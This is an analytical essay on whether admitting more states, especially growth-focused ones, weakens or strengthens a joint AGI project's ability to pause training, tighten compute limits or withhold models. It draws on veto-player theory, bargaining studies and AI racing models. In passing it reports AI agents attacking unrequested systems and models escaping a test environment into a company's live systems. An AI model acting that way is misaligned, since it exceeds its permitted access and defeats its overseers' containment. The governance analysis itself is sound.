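# Whether wider membership makes it harder for a joint AGI project to slow down or block unsafe steps

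## The decisions at stake and the states that might join

In a joint AGI project, several governments would oversee and share the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people do. No such project exists. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) noted that no international organisation was running a frontier AGI effort and no national government was publicly known to be running one. The leading developers are still private companies. Researchers have nonetheless drawn up plans for joint projects that more states could join later. Some of those states care mostly about growth and catching up. If they joined, they would have a say in when the project slows down or stops, which could make stopping harder or easier. Because there is no project to observe, the evidence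 has to come from voting arithmetic, from what governments have said and signed, and from other international bodies that took in new members.

### Three designs

- Intelsat for AGI, which the research organisation Forethought proposes in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is a US-led body of nine founding democracies that would hire companies to build AGI and sell stakes to other states.
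- The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, put forward, is a single secure institution that alone may train the most advanced AI, while its member states ban such training everywhere else.
- Open global investment, Bostrom's own proposal, leaves AGI to one or more companies under a host government's rules and invites investors from all over the world, foreign governments included, to buy shares.

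The original Intelsat was the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Its permanent agreements took effect in 1973, and it became a private company in 2001 (Forethought, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*). The model appeals to Forethought because the United States could run a joint AGI project from day to day while other countries had real influence over a small number of decisions (Forethought, *The International AGI Project Series*, 2026). Votes would depend on investment, and the most important matters would need a two-thirds majority.

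Hausenloy and colleagues want an early and credible promise that every nation can take part, because a ban on development outside the project is only as effective as its coverage. They also recognize that having many members makes secrecy harder, so they suggest that many nations join the ban but only a few take part in the most advanced research. They do not specify a voting rule.

Open global investment differs from the other designs because the host government keeps the legal power to block a product or shut down development until the company meets safety standards. A foreign government could buy shares and vote them, but adding shareholders would not take that power away. The question of how wider membership affects safety decisions therefore applies mainly to Intelsat for AGI, MAGIC and similar designs.

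### What restraint would consist of

A restraint decision is a decision to pause training, to tighten a limit on training or to withhold a model from use.

Pausing is the simplest of these decisions. Forethought wants a project that could stop for a few months at a time during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. The company Anthropic provides a modest real example. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (the work of making a model pursue what its developers intend).

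Limits on training are usually set as an amount of computing. In Forethought's draft treaty, member states may train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP only if the project approves. FLOP are floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs during training. Lowering the threshold to 10^26 would extend the approval requirement to runs a tenth as large.

A project can withhold a finished model by not releasing it to users or by not sharing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. Forethought counts the timing of both kinds of release among the major decisions. Anthropic has also set a small precedent by holding back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

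The common phrase "raising the threshold" can mean two opposite things. A project that raises its safety requirement, for example by demanding that a model pass more tests before release, becomes more careful. But if runs above 10^27 need approval and the project raises that limit to 10^28, it becomes less careful, because a run of 3 × 10^27 no longer needs approval. In this report, "tightening a threshold" always means lowering the amount of computing or level of dangerous capability at which approval or safeguards become compulsory.

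As algorithms improve, developers get the same capability from less computing, which is why Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to lower its computing limit over time. Suppose methods become ten times as efficient. A run of 10^26 then yields what used to take 10^27, so a limit left at 10^27 is in effect ten times looser. If members cannot agree to lower the limit, it will therefore become more permissive without anyone voting to loosen it.

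### How a group decides, and what happens if it does not

The analysis below relies mainly on four terms from the study of voting. The decision rule is the share or combination of votes needed to adopt a decision. The default is what happens if the members adopt nothing. A veto player is a member whose agreement is needed to change the default. A blocking minority is the smallest group of votes that can prevent a decision.

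In a hypothetical project with ten members, one vote each, and a two-thirds rule, a decision needs seven votes to pass, so any four members form a blocking minority. The pivotal member is the one whose vote raises the count from six to seven. No single state is a veto player under this rule, but all ten would be if decisions had to be unanimous.

Suppose that tests on a half-trained model produce alarming results, and four of the ten governments want to continue anyway. If training continues by default, the other six need a seventh vote to pause it. If training stays halted until members vote to resume, the four need three more votes. The default therefore decides the outcome unless a government changes its position. MAGIC's default is cautious, since it would stop building and wait for new evidence if it could not prove a system safe.

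A safety veto is the power of one member, or of a minority, to stop a training run or a release. Forethought's plan includes something close to one in hardware. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, but states that joined later would not. Forethought proposed the switches to guard against the United States seizing the data centres after AGI arrives, but they would presumably also stop a dangerous training run.

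### Why the question became practical in 2026

Calls to slow AI down go back to at least 2023, and in 2026 they began to come from the people building it. In June, at a closed lunch during the G7 summit, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that nothing binding came of it. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort on the technical and governance tools needed to set the pace of automated AI development.

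Then, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Unlike a pause, this "pacing" would let training continue, but companies would have to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would check that they had. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis all endorsed the call within nine hours.

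Amodei admitted that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China, because beyond that Chinese projects would pull ahead. David Sacks, a former Trump official, and others in Silicon Valley answered that slowing down simply lets adversaries catch up. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, instead concludes that a deal between countries is probably unavoidable. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. If Lifland is right, it is worth carefully designing a body in which several governments can agree to stop, and carefully choosing its members.

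The US government wants no such body. President Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that the country "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). He added that he would not "stifle growth" (Xinhua, 2026, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had just asked for "responsible pacing" and a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Amodei and Altman were also on their way to the UN to ask for oversight (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

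That leaves Intelsat for AGI without its indispensable member for now, though Forethought wrote the plan in case some event suddenly changed political sentiment. The September speeches also didn't fit a common assumption about who would resist restraint. The head of state who talked about growth led the richest prospective founder, while President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil, a country that would join late if at all, used the same General Assembly debate to ask for regulation of AI and the big technology companies. But Lula asked for rules, transparency and ethical boundaries, which falls short of asking anyone to halt a training run.

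### What "development-first" covers

*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), by two scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, gives the most detailed classification of the states that might join. It sorts developing and emerging countries into four types using two scales, capability and orientation. Capability covers data centres and chips, research, capital, skilled people, and working regulators. Orientation is what a government mainly wants from AI policy, which Cai and Guan judge from national strategies, draft laws, budgets and partnerships.

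| Type | Capability | Main aim of AI policy | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Low to medium | Growth and better public services, such as farming, health and schooling | Most African Union members, including Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda and Ghana |
| Rule-balancing | Medium | Freedom of movement between rival foreign rulebooks, through non-binding regional guidelines | Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia |
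| Sovereignty-shaping | Medium to high | Computing, models and rules of their own, and influence over the international agenda | India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia |
| External-embedding | Weak | Ready-made rules from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies | Pacific island and Caribbean states |

Cai and Guan add that governments with a development-first policy accept that AI is risky. These governments object to a version of AI governance that consists of frontier safety and expensive compliance, which they fear would stifle innovation at home before it starts. A state's type is not permanent, and in the same year a state can copy EU rules on data protection, pursue growth in industrial policy and invoke sovereignty at the UN. The typology also has a gap for this report's question, since a national AI strategy about crop yields and clinics is a poor guide to how the government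 would vote on a pause in another country's data centre.

In ordinary debate, "development-first" is used much more broadly than the Fudan type of that name. Here it means any state whose stated AI priority is growth, access and catching up, rather than frontier risk, which includes much of the sovereignty-shaping group. The label therefore covers governments with quite different interests. Rwanda has about three data centres and needs affordable access to models that others build. India has about 296 data centres, and a national programme that has deployed more than 38,000 of the specialised chips used for AI. Even within the sovereignty-shaping group, Cai and Guan separate India and Brazil, which press for rules and public goods, from the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which invest in computing and want to become regional hubs. A pause might delay Rwanda's access to better tools,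 while it could cost a Gulf investor the return on a very large investment.

Which of these states would join depends on the project's design. Forethought reserves seats on the governing board for countries with more than 1% of the investment, and expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. One per cent of that is $10 billion, eight times the five-year budget of India's national AI programme. Under those terms, the newcomers with board seats would be a few large or oil-rich states, and most African governments would receive benefits without joining. MAGIC, which promises membership to all, would bring in far more of the countries that Cai and Guan call development-first.

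Such members might weaken restraint, because each adds a vote for carrying on and another government that the more cautious members have to persuade. They might instead strengthen it, because each brings more of the world's potential AI development under common limits and may add another government able to say no to an unsafe step.

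## The case that more members mean weaker restraint

Suppose a joint AGI project continues training until every member agrees to stop. Each new member is then another government that can refuse. If nine cautious governments admit a tenth that is less willing to accept delay, the project will probably pause less often and for shorter periods, and in the worst case it won't be able to pause at all. Nobody can test this on an AGI project, but political science has a general theory of why it would happen, and economics offers a second argument, based on how long agreement takes.

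### Why an extra veto never makes change easier

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) sought to compare presidents, parliaments, upper houses and coalitions in a single way, by asking how many actors in each system must consent before policy can change and how far apart their positions are.

In Tsebelis's model, each veto player has an ideal outcome and accepts a change if the result would be at least as close to that ideal as the default is. The changes that all the veto players accept form the winset.

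When a veto player joins, the original members must still accept any change, so the new winset lies wholly inside the old one. It may shrink or stay the same, but it cannot grow, however much the newcomer wants change and however many issues the members are deciding. Tsebelis also shows that moving a player further away along the same line never enlarges the winset and may shrink it.

A small winset can mean no change at all, because players won't bother with a small move if changing policy is itself costly. Halting and restarting a very large training run would surely be costly, since expensive chips would stand idle. Members who could agree only on a week's pause might well not pause.

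Whether this is bad depends on the default. People who like the status quo should like institutions that protect it, though Tsebelis (2000) remarks in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* that people often forget this. If training were halted by default, the same newcomer's veto would make it harder to resume.

### A pause measured in months

Suppose three members must agree unanimously on how long to pause, and there is no pause if they fail to agree. Their ideal pauses are six, four and two months. For the member that wants two months, a four-month pause is as bad as no pause, because both are two months from its ideal, so it will accept at most four. By the same reasoning, each member's limit is twice its ideal.

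| Member's ideal pause | Longest pause it accepts |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months |
| 4 months | 8 months |
| 2 months | 4 months |
| 1 month (newcomer) | 2 months |

The three original members can agree on any pause of up to four months. Once the newcomer joins, the most all four can agree on is two months, because the least willing member sets the limit. Three of the four governments still want at least two months, and two of them want far more.

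The outcome within that limit depends partly on who makes the proposal. Tsebelis shows that a player who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer gets its favorite of the outcomes the others will accept. Before the enlargement, the member that wants six months would propose four and get it, but afterwards it could get only two. If the newcomer controlled the proposal, it would offer one month, and the others would accept because they prefer one month to none.

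The factor of two comes from assuming that a pause a month too long is as bad as one a month too short. A government that minds a pause being too long more than it minds one being too short would have a lower limit. The direction of the effect would be the same, and a government that wanted no pause would bring the limit to zero.

The example also assumes that the newcomer has a veto. Under Forethought's plan for an Intelsat for AGI, no state that joined late would have one of its own. The argument applies most directly to a body like MAGIC, if its members chose to decide unanimously. But governments sometimes act as if they had vetoes that the written rules do not give them. The European Community's treaty allowed ministers to decide some matters by qualified majority, but under the Luxembourg compromise they made unanimity the norm until the late 1980s. Tsebelis uses the case to show how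 much easier change became afterwards. The original Intelsat had weighted voting, but its interim committee still made most of its decisions unanimously, according to Forethought. A joint AGI project with a majority rule could also come to decide unanimously in practice, especially if its members feared that an outvoted government would leave.

### The time that agreement takes

The months-of-pause example assumes that the members reach agreement instantly. Real governments would have to negotiate, and training would continue by default until they agreed.

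In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weigh two drawbacks of any decision rule. One is the harm that a member expects from decisions it dislikes. This falls as the rule requires more members to agree and reaches zero under unanimity, which is a good reason for a government to ask for a veto. The other is the difficulty of reaching agreement, which rises as more members must consent. Under majority rule, the others can replace a member that demands too much. Under unanimity they need every member's consent, which gives each member "a monopoly of an essential resource". Buchanan and Tullock conclude that members then gain by being stubborn, and that agreement may become almost impossible in a group of substantial size.

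In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the same book, Buchanan and Tullock argue that bargaining gets harder as a group grows. When two parties bargain, each knows that its refusal would wreck the deal. With three, each has less responsibility for the result and less certainty about the others, so it concedes less readily. Buchanan and Tullock expect the time and effort each member spends on reaching agreement to keep rising as the group grows, probably at an increasing rate. They also expect members of mixed groups to hold out for longer, because they know less about each other's wants and tactics. Adding Gulf investors, India and several African governments to a club of close American allies would make the project both larger and more mixed.

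The main problem with bargaining over a pause is the delay. Suppose alarming test results arrive with six weeks left in a three-month training run. If members need two months to agree on a pause, the run will finish before they can stop it. They could still refuse to release the model, but somebody could steal it. Anthropic, by contrast, needed no other company's or government's consent to put off its next training run.

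*Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment at Oxford in which 101 students divided sums of money in groups of three or seven, under either majority rule or unanimity. Each time a proposal failed, the money shrank by half. The table gives the share of first-round proposals that passed.

| Rule | Groups of three | Groups of seven |
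|---|---|---|
| Majority | 88% | 75% |
| Unanimity | 74% | 67% |

Larger groups failed more often under both rules, as Buchanan and Tullock had predicted. They also predicted that unanimity would hinder larger groups more, but it lowered the pass rate by 14 percentage points in groups of three and by only 8 in groups of seven.

The share of proposals that passed under unanimity also fell much less than it would have if each recipient had voted independently and been as likely to say yes as in the groups of three. In that case, only about 41% of proposals would have passed in the groups of seven. The students evidently adjusted their offers or their votes to the size of the group. This is mild evidence that seven governments could still act in time, though students sharing £50 did not answer to voters and had no reason to doubt what the prize was worth.

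Governments would have private information about how much a pause would hurt them, which gives them a reason to hold out. Piazolo and Vanberg (2025), in *Legislative bargaining with private information*, model a proposer and two responders, each of which privately knows how well it would do without a deal. Under unanimity, the proposer must offer the responders more, because each gains from seeming to have a good alternative. Delay and breakdown are also more likely than under majority rule, except in very restrictive conditions. In a joint project, a government willing to pause for three months might claim it could accept only one, hoping for a concession.

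Slow agreement can be useful. Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2023), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, study groups dividing a prize that may grow if they wait. In theory, majority rule can lead such groups to settle too early, while unanimity never does, and their experiment supports this. Releasing a finished model may be a similar decision, since members could learn more about its safety by waiting. But delay does harm when members are deciding whether to pause a training run in progress, because a pause is worth less with each week of training that comes before it.

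Forethought favours having few founders partly because a small group would negotiate faster and could make decisions with less effort once the project was running. Its main evidence is the original Intelsat. The United States passed its satellite law in August 1962 and decided within a month to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the talks. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc, which left even fewer parties, and the interim agreements were ready for signature two years later. The definitive agreements, which had to be open to many more states, took from 1969 to 1973. This comparison exaggerates the effect of numbers, because negotiators in the second round also had to take management of the system and a large share of the votes away from the Americans. It also shows only how long it takes to found an organisation, and a project that was slow to found might still have a quick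 procedure for emergencies.

In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock favor enlarging a group as long as the harm done by outsiders exceeds the extra time and effort of deciding with them as members. By that test, admitting a state with no prospect of training a dangerous model makes bargaining harder and removes little risk, but admitting a state that could build one may be worth a good deal of delay.

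### When a new member changes nothing

The main objection to the veto argument comes from Tsebelis himself. Suppose the newcomer in the example wants a pause of three months instead of one, and would accept up to six. The member that wants two months still refuses anything over four, so the limit stays at four and the newcomer's veto has no effect. Tsebelis calls this absorption. A new veto player whose ideal lies among those of the existing players does not change the winset.

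The proof uses a choice between a three-month pause and no pause. Any government that wants a pause of more than a month and a half is closer to three months than to zero, so it prefers the three-month pause. If every existing member prefers that pause, they all want more than a month and a half, and so does any newcomer whose preferred length falls between theirs. The newcomer therefore won't reject the pause either.

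In this example a newcomer that wanted ten months would make no difference either. With a default of zero, a newcomer changes the limit only if it is less willing to pause than every current member. Twenty new states that each wanted three months would not lower the limit, although they might slow down the talks. A single state that wanted half a month would lower it to one month. The number of development-first states and their average opinion are therefore poor guides to how much they would weaken restraint.

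### Whether the United States already sets the limit

Absorption matters a great deal if the leading state has a veto and is already the member least willing to stop. Forethought's proposal would give the United States 52% of the votes, enough to block any decision. President Trump's hostility to international control of AI gives little reason to expect a long pause if a half-trained model produced alarming test results, though his administration could still choose one.

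If the United States wants a pause of half a month and the other founders want six, four and two months, the limit is one month, because the United States would accept up to twice the pause it wants. A development-first state that wants one month would accept up to two, so admitting it would not change the limit. If the United States wants no pause, the limit is zero regardless of who the other members are.

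The American position may also outlast this president. Unless China slowed down too, a more cautious president could slow down only for as long as the American lead lasted, as Amodei admitted. Rwanda and Brazil may want better AI soon, but they have no lead to lose to a rival during a pause. On present evidence, the United States is a more likely obstacle to a pause than most of the states that might join later, and absorption is a strong answer to the claim that those states would weaken a project under its current leadership.

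The answer is weaker when members decide several things at once. Tsebelis's result covers a newcomer whose ideal outcome lies among the other members' when all the issues are taken together. A pause would probably come with other terms, such as how much computing members may use for hospitals and schools while the frontier run is paused. A newcomer with a moderate view on the length of the pause but an extreme one on access could block a package that every founder accepts. Cai and Guan's account of development-first states suggests this is quite likely, since these governments mainly want access and growth.

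Absorption also does not remove the difficulty of bargaining. It assumes that each member votes according to its real ideal and that everyone knows what that ideal is. A newcomer that really wants three months, and so should make no difference, can still pretend to want one month or demand payment before it agrees.

### What happens when governments change

A project that admits members on the basis of today's governments may have to make its most important decisions under different ones. The next American presidential term begins in January 2029. Suppose every member must agree to a pause, and each will accept one up to twice as long as it wants. If the old administration wants half a month, the limit is one month, and admitting a state that wants one month doesn't change it. Suppose the new administration then wants five months, which leaves a founder that wants two as the least willing.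 The founders alone could now agree on up to four months, but the newcomer halves that limit to two.

Tsebelis similarly shows that replacing one veto player can allow a change that was previously impossible, depending on who else must agree.

France provides a real case of an absorbed veto taking effect again. Tsebelis counts the French president's power to refuse government ordinances as absorbed whenever the president and the parliamentary majority are on the same side. When President François Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances. The majority bypassed him by passing the measures as ordinary laws, which did not need his agreement. A joint AGI project would have such a way around a veto only if its treaty provided one.

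Each additional member with a veto also raises the chance that at least one government will oppose a pause when one is needed. Suppose, for illustration, that each government independently has a 5% chance of opposing any pause when the question comes up. The chance that none opposes it is about 63% with nine members and about 36% with twenty. Real governments influence one another and react to the same test results, so the drop would probably be less steep. But the chance would still fall even if the newcomers were no more optimistic about AI than the founders.

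A coalition can sometimes drop a partner that blocks it. In the 1980s the French Socialists could not agree on an austerity programme with the Communists in their government, and Tsebelis notes that the Socialists had to drop the Communists to enact it. States in a treaty organisation are harder to remove. Forethought's list of major decisions includes rejecting an applicant, but not expelling a member.

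## The case that more members mean stronger restraint

There is a serious case that admitting more states strengthens restraint. The veto argument applies only to newcomers that want shorter pauses than the founders do, and some states may want longer ones. A government kept out of the project could also host the training run that the members had agreed to stop. The case rests on four mechanisms, each of which depends on its own assumption.

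### States with no lead to lose

A country without a frontier laboratory can't win the race to AGI, so it has no lead to lose in a pause, but an accident could still harm it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and got into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face (MK, 2026, *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*). An attack like that could hit computers anywhere. MK argues that countries without frontier laboratories deserve a say before the disruption reaches them.

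The economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives some idea of how much the lead matters. In it, three AI companies race for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. A racing company accepts a month's delay only if the delay cuts the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) by at least 8.3 percentage points, because the company would lose ground to its rivals and counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. If a common rule slowed all three equally, a cut of 0.25 points would be enough. These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not estimates of real risks.

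A government with no company in the race should be near the lower figure, but only if it is equally patient, because the 0.25 comes entirely from a discount rate of 3% a year. A government that hopes AI will make up for a shortage of doctors and teachers may lose much more by waiting. If it lost 5% of what it expected from AGI with each month of delay, it would want 5 points off the hazard, which is closer to the racing company's demand than to the patient one's.

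A pause might also give such a state time to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) starts from forecasters' judgment that a country six months behind would need about 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped. For that to hold, about 81% of the follower's initial progress must come from ideas spreading from the leader, and this spread slows to nothing as the gap closes. In this model, a state with no frontier research of its own would never fully catch up, but at the rate of spread Gan uses, it would still close almost half the gap during a six-month halt. That rate describes a close rival with large laboratories, so it probably overstates how fast most development-first states would close the gap.

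### When a pause freezes the hierarchy

The follower catches up only if it continues while the leader stops. If both stop, the gap in Gan's model doesn't change. MK supports a temporary pause but warns that, without wider access to AI, a pause "would merely freeze the existing hierarchy" and preserve the American and Chinese lead. In trade policy, this complaint is known as "kicking away the ladder," meaning that a country gets rich by one route and then closes that route to others.

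The fairness of the complaint depends on where the limit is set. If Forethought's project paused its frontier run, India and Brazil could keep training models below the project's limit of 10^27 FLOP and narrow the gap until they reached that limit.

A much lower limit would affect them directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban all training above 10^24 FLOP. That is a thousandth of Forethought's threshold, and less than the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Countries could keep using the models they already had, including large ones trained before the ban, but a latecomer could not train one on the same scale.

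So the same government could willingly vote to pause frontier development but refuse to tighten a threshold, and its general view of "restraint" would be a poor predictor of its votes.

### Fewer places for a banned training run

When a rule covers only some countries, the activity it forbids tends to move to the others. Climate economists call this leakage. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They expect that if both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would overtake both, probably within a couple of years.

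Leakage can happen without a government setting out to build AGI. In a separate proposal for stopping the spread of superintelligence, MIRI expects companies to move research abroad, researchers to emigrate, and less careful foreign firms to undercut those that bear the cost of safety rules. Investors in data centres already care a great deal about delay. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million. It ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive locations, but a year's delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. These estimates cover delays in getting a data centre running, but a long pause in training could plausibly send investors to the same places.

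*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of why extra competitors are dangerous. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds AI first and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A high µ means capability matters more to winning than skimping on safety does. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

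In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, in which case it has only added ε to the chance of disaster. The expected gain equals the expected loss when s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en) as long as µ is less than en.

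The number of teams matters because a shortcut improves a team's odds by the same amount however many rivals it has, while its chance of having to live with the result of that shortcut shrinks as the field grows. With µ and e both set to 1, the formulas give these risks:

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
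| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging groups to merge. They also suggest joint projects to reduce enmity, which helps even if the number of teams stays the same. In the simplest version of the model, with five teams, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 80% to 60%.

Most later models give similar results. In Gan's model of racing companies, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, less of it goes to safety and more to speed. *To regulate or not* (2019) adds the simpler reason that a larger group is more likely to contain a team that always ignores safety, and that team then wins.

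The arithmetic of the veto problem also applies to states outside the ban. If twenty such states each have an independent 5% chance of hosting a forbidden run, the chance that none does is again about 36%. If ten of them join and keep the ban, it rises to about 60%, but each of the ten may then be able to refuse a pause. Whether admitting a state reduces the overall danger depends on whether that state is better placed to build a dangerous model or to block a vote.

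### How far the leakage argument reaches

Most states could not build a rival AGI project. In the racing models, every team is a real contender, but ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites an Oxford analysis in which only 32 countries hosted data centres fit for advanced AI work and more than 150 had none. Admitting a state with no such data centre removes no team from the race today. Even among contenders, removing a team reduces risk much less when there are many teams. In the simplest version of the racing model, going from three teams to two lowers risk by 17 percentage points, while going from ten to nine lowers it by about one.

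Extra teams can even make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is about 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

A few development-first states are real contenders, or soon could be. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced data centres of a gigawatt or more that add up to 5 gigawatts in the Emirates, 5 in India, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia and 2.5 in Brazil. They total 16 gigawatts, compared with 21 projected for all of Europe by 2031, though some of the announced centres may never open. A state that obtained enough chips could also move quickly. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took around four months.

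Members would have to be inspected, because one could sign up and still train in secret. Inspections would also have to get faster over time. In Gan's model of agreements between countries, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a follower that started cheating at the beginning would need 12 months to reach the halted leader, but one that started after two years would need only 5.7 months.

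My larger doubt is whether leakage bears on who gets a vote. Leakage is a reason to bring a state under the ban, but a state can be under the ban without having a vote on when to pause. Scher and colleagues want every country covered, yet their executive council starts with just the United States and China, and they deliberately limit how many parties must consent to a change. Leakage supports giving a state a vote only if the state would refuse to sign without one and its signature is worth having.

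### Whether the chip-makers could do it alone

MIRI goes further and argues that a ban can work without most of the world. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build, and Korean and American firms dominate the market for the memory they need. If the United States, China and their close allies acted together, no outsider could make up-to-date AI hardware, and the chips outsiders already had would wear out or become obsolete. The coalition would also monitor anyone renting its computing power from abroad and forbid its citizens to help with banned research anywhere.

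I find this argument convincing for states that own few chips. It is weaker for the Emirates or India, and MIRI itself says it is vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join. Controlling chips also becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, so the coalition would have to track smaller and smaller clusters in a growing number of countries.

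A coalition able to enforce a pause will do so only if its members want one. The closest existing example is Pax Silica, a US-led group formed to secure the supply chain for chips and AI. Its members include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, India, Qatar and the Emirates (The National, 2026). Bloomberg's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports that India signed in February. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some people call the group a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply, but that its declared aim is growth. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" and not primarily through restriction.

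Pax Silica does not include China, whose participation MIRI's plan requires. Several governments that put development first have already joined Pax Silica, so a coalition of chip-holders would not necessarily keep such governments out.

### A check on the leading government

Wider membership could also restrain the project's most powerful member. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* expects governments in a coalition to demand checks and balances, because each will fear that the others will disempower it. Besides the kill switches, Forethought proposes encrypting the model's weights and giving each founder a part. If the United States wanted to rush out a model to stay ahead of China, its partners would have some way to resist.

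This works only if the partners have real power and use it for safety. With 52% of the votes, the United States could alone decide anything not on Forethought's list of major decisions. That list includes releases but not pausing a training run, so the partners could delay a release but could not order a pause unless the project's scaling policy already required one. That policy needs a two-thirds majority. States that joined later would have even less power, since they would have no kill switch and hold no part of the weights.

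Fear of American dominance also doesn't necessarily make a government cautious. Releasing a model's weights to everyone might be the easiest way to reduce the American advantage, and a new member with that aim would vote against withholding the model. Forethought's argument is also specifically about democracies, because Forethought thinks their leaders seldom want authoritarian rule, so it gives much less reason to expect the same from Gulf monarchies.

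### Rules that members helped to write

A ban may hold better if the governments under it helped to write it. Finke considers an agreement whose members have no technical means of switching off each other's AI development. Their main reason to comply is then that breaking the rules would damage their reputations. That damage is presumably greater for a government that argued for the rules than for one that had them imposed on it. Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Centre on AI Governance, said at India's AI summit in February that people with time and resources had dominated past standard-setting, which tended to exclude experts from the global south (reported in Davison (2026), *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*).

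But legitimacy helps restraint only when the agreed rule would actually stop something, and a text can become more widely acceptable because it requires less. Davison describes the summit's final document as having the support of 88 countries and international organisations. It emphasised wider access to AI resources, and the countries did not agree on how to regulate AI. Every signatory could comply with it while training continued at full speed. Finke also expects governments to want a plausible way out in case their view of AI changes, and the harder a treaty makes it to leave, the fewer governments will sign.

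### From being affected to voting for a pause

Of the four mechanisms, leakage has the best support from formal models, but it can work without giving newcomers a vote. If newcomers do get votes, the effect on restraint depends largely on how they would use them, and being at risk from AGI does not guarantee that they would vote to slow down or block unsafe steps.

A government weighing a pause might multiply how much it thinks the pause would lower the chance of disaster by what it would lose in a disaster, then compare the result with what it would lose by waiting. Suppose two governments would each lose 100 in a disaster and 2 by waiting. One thinks the pause would lower the chance of disaster by five percentage points, so it expects to save 5 and votes to stop. The other thinks the reduction would be one point, so it expects to save 1 and votes to continue, even though it would lose just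 as much in a disaster.

The fact that Nigeria or India would suffer from an American accident shows only that L is large. Optimism about AI lowers p, and urgent hopes for growth raise c. The case for wider membership therefore has to show that enough of these governments would vote to stop a training run even if that delayed something they wanted.

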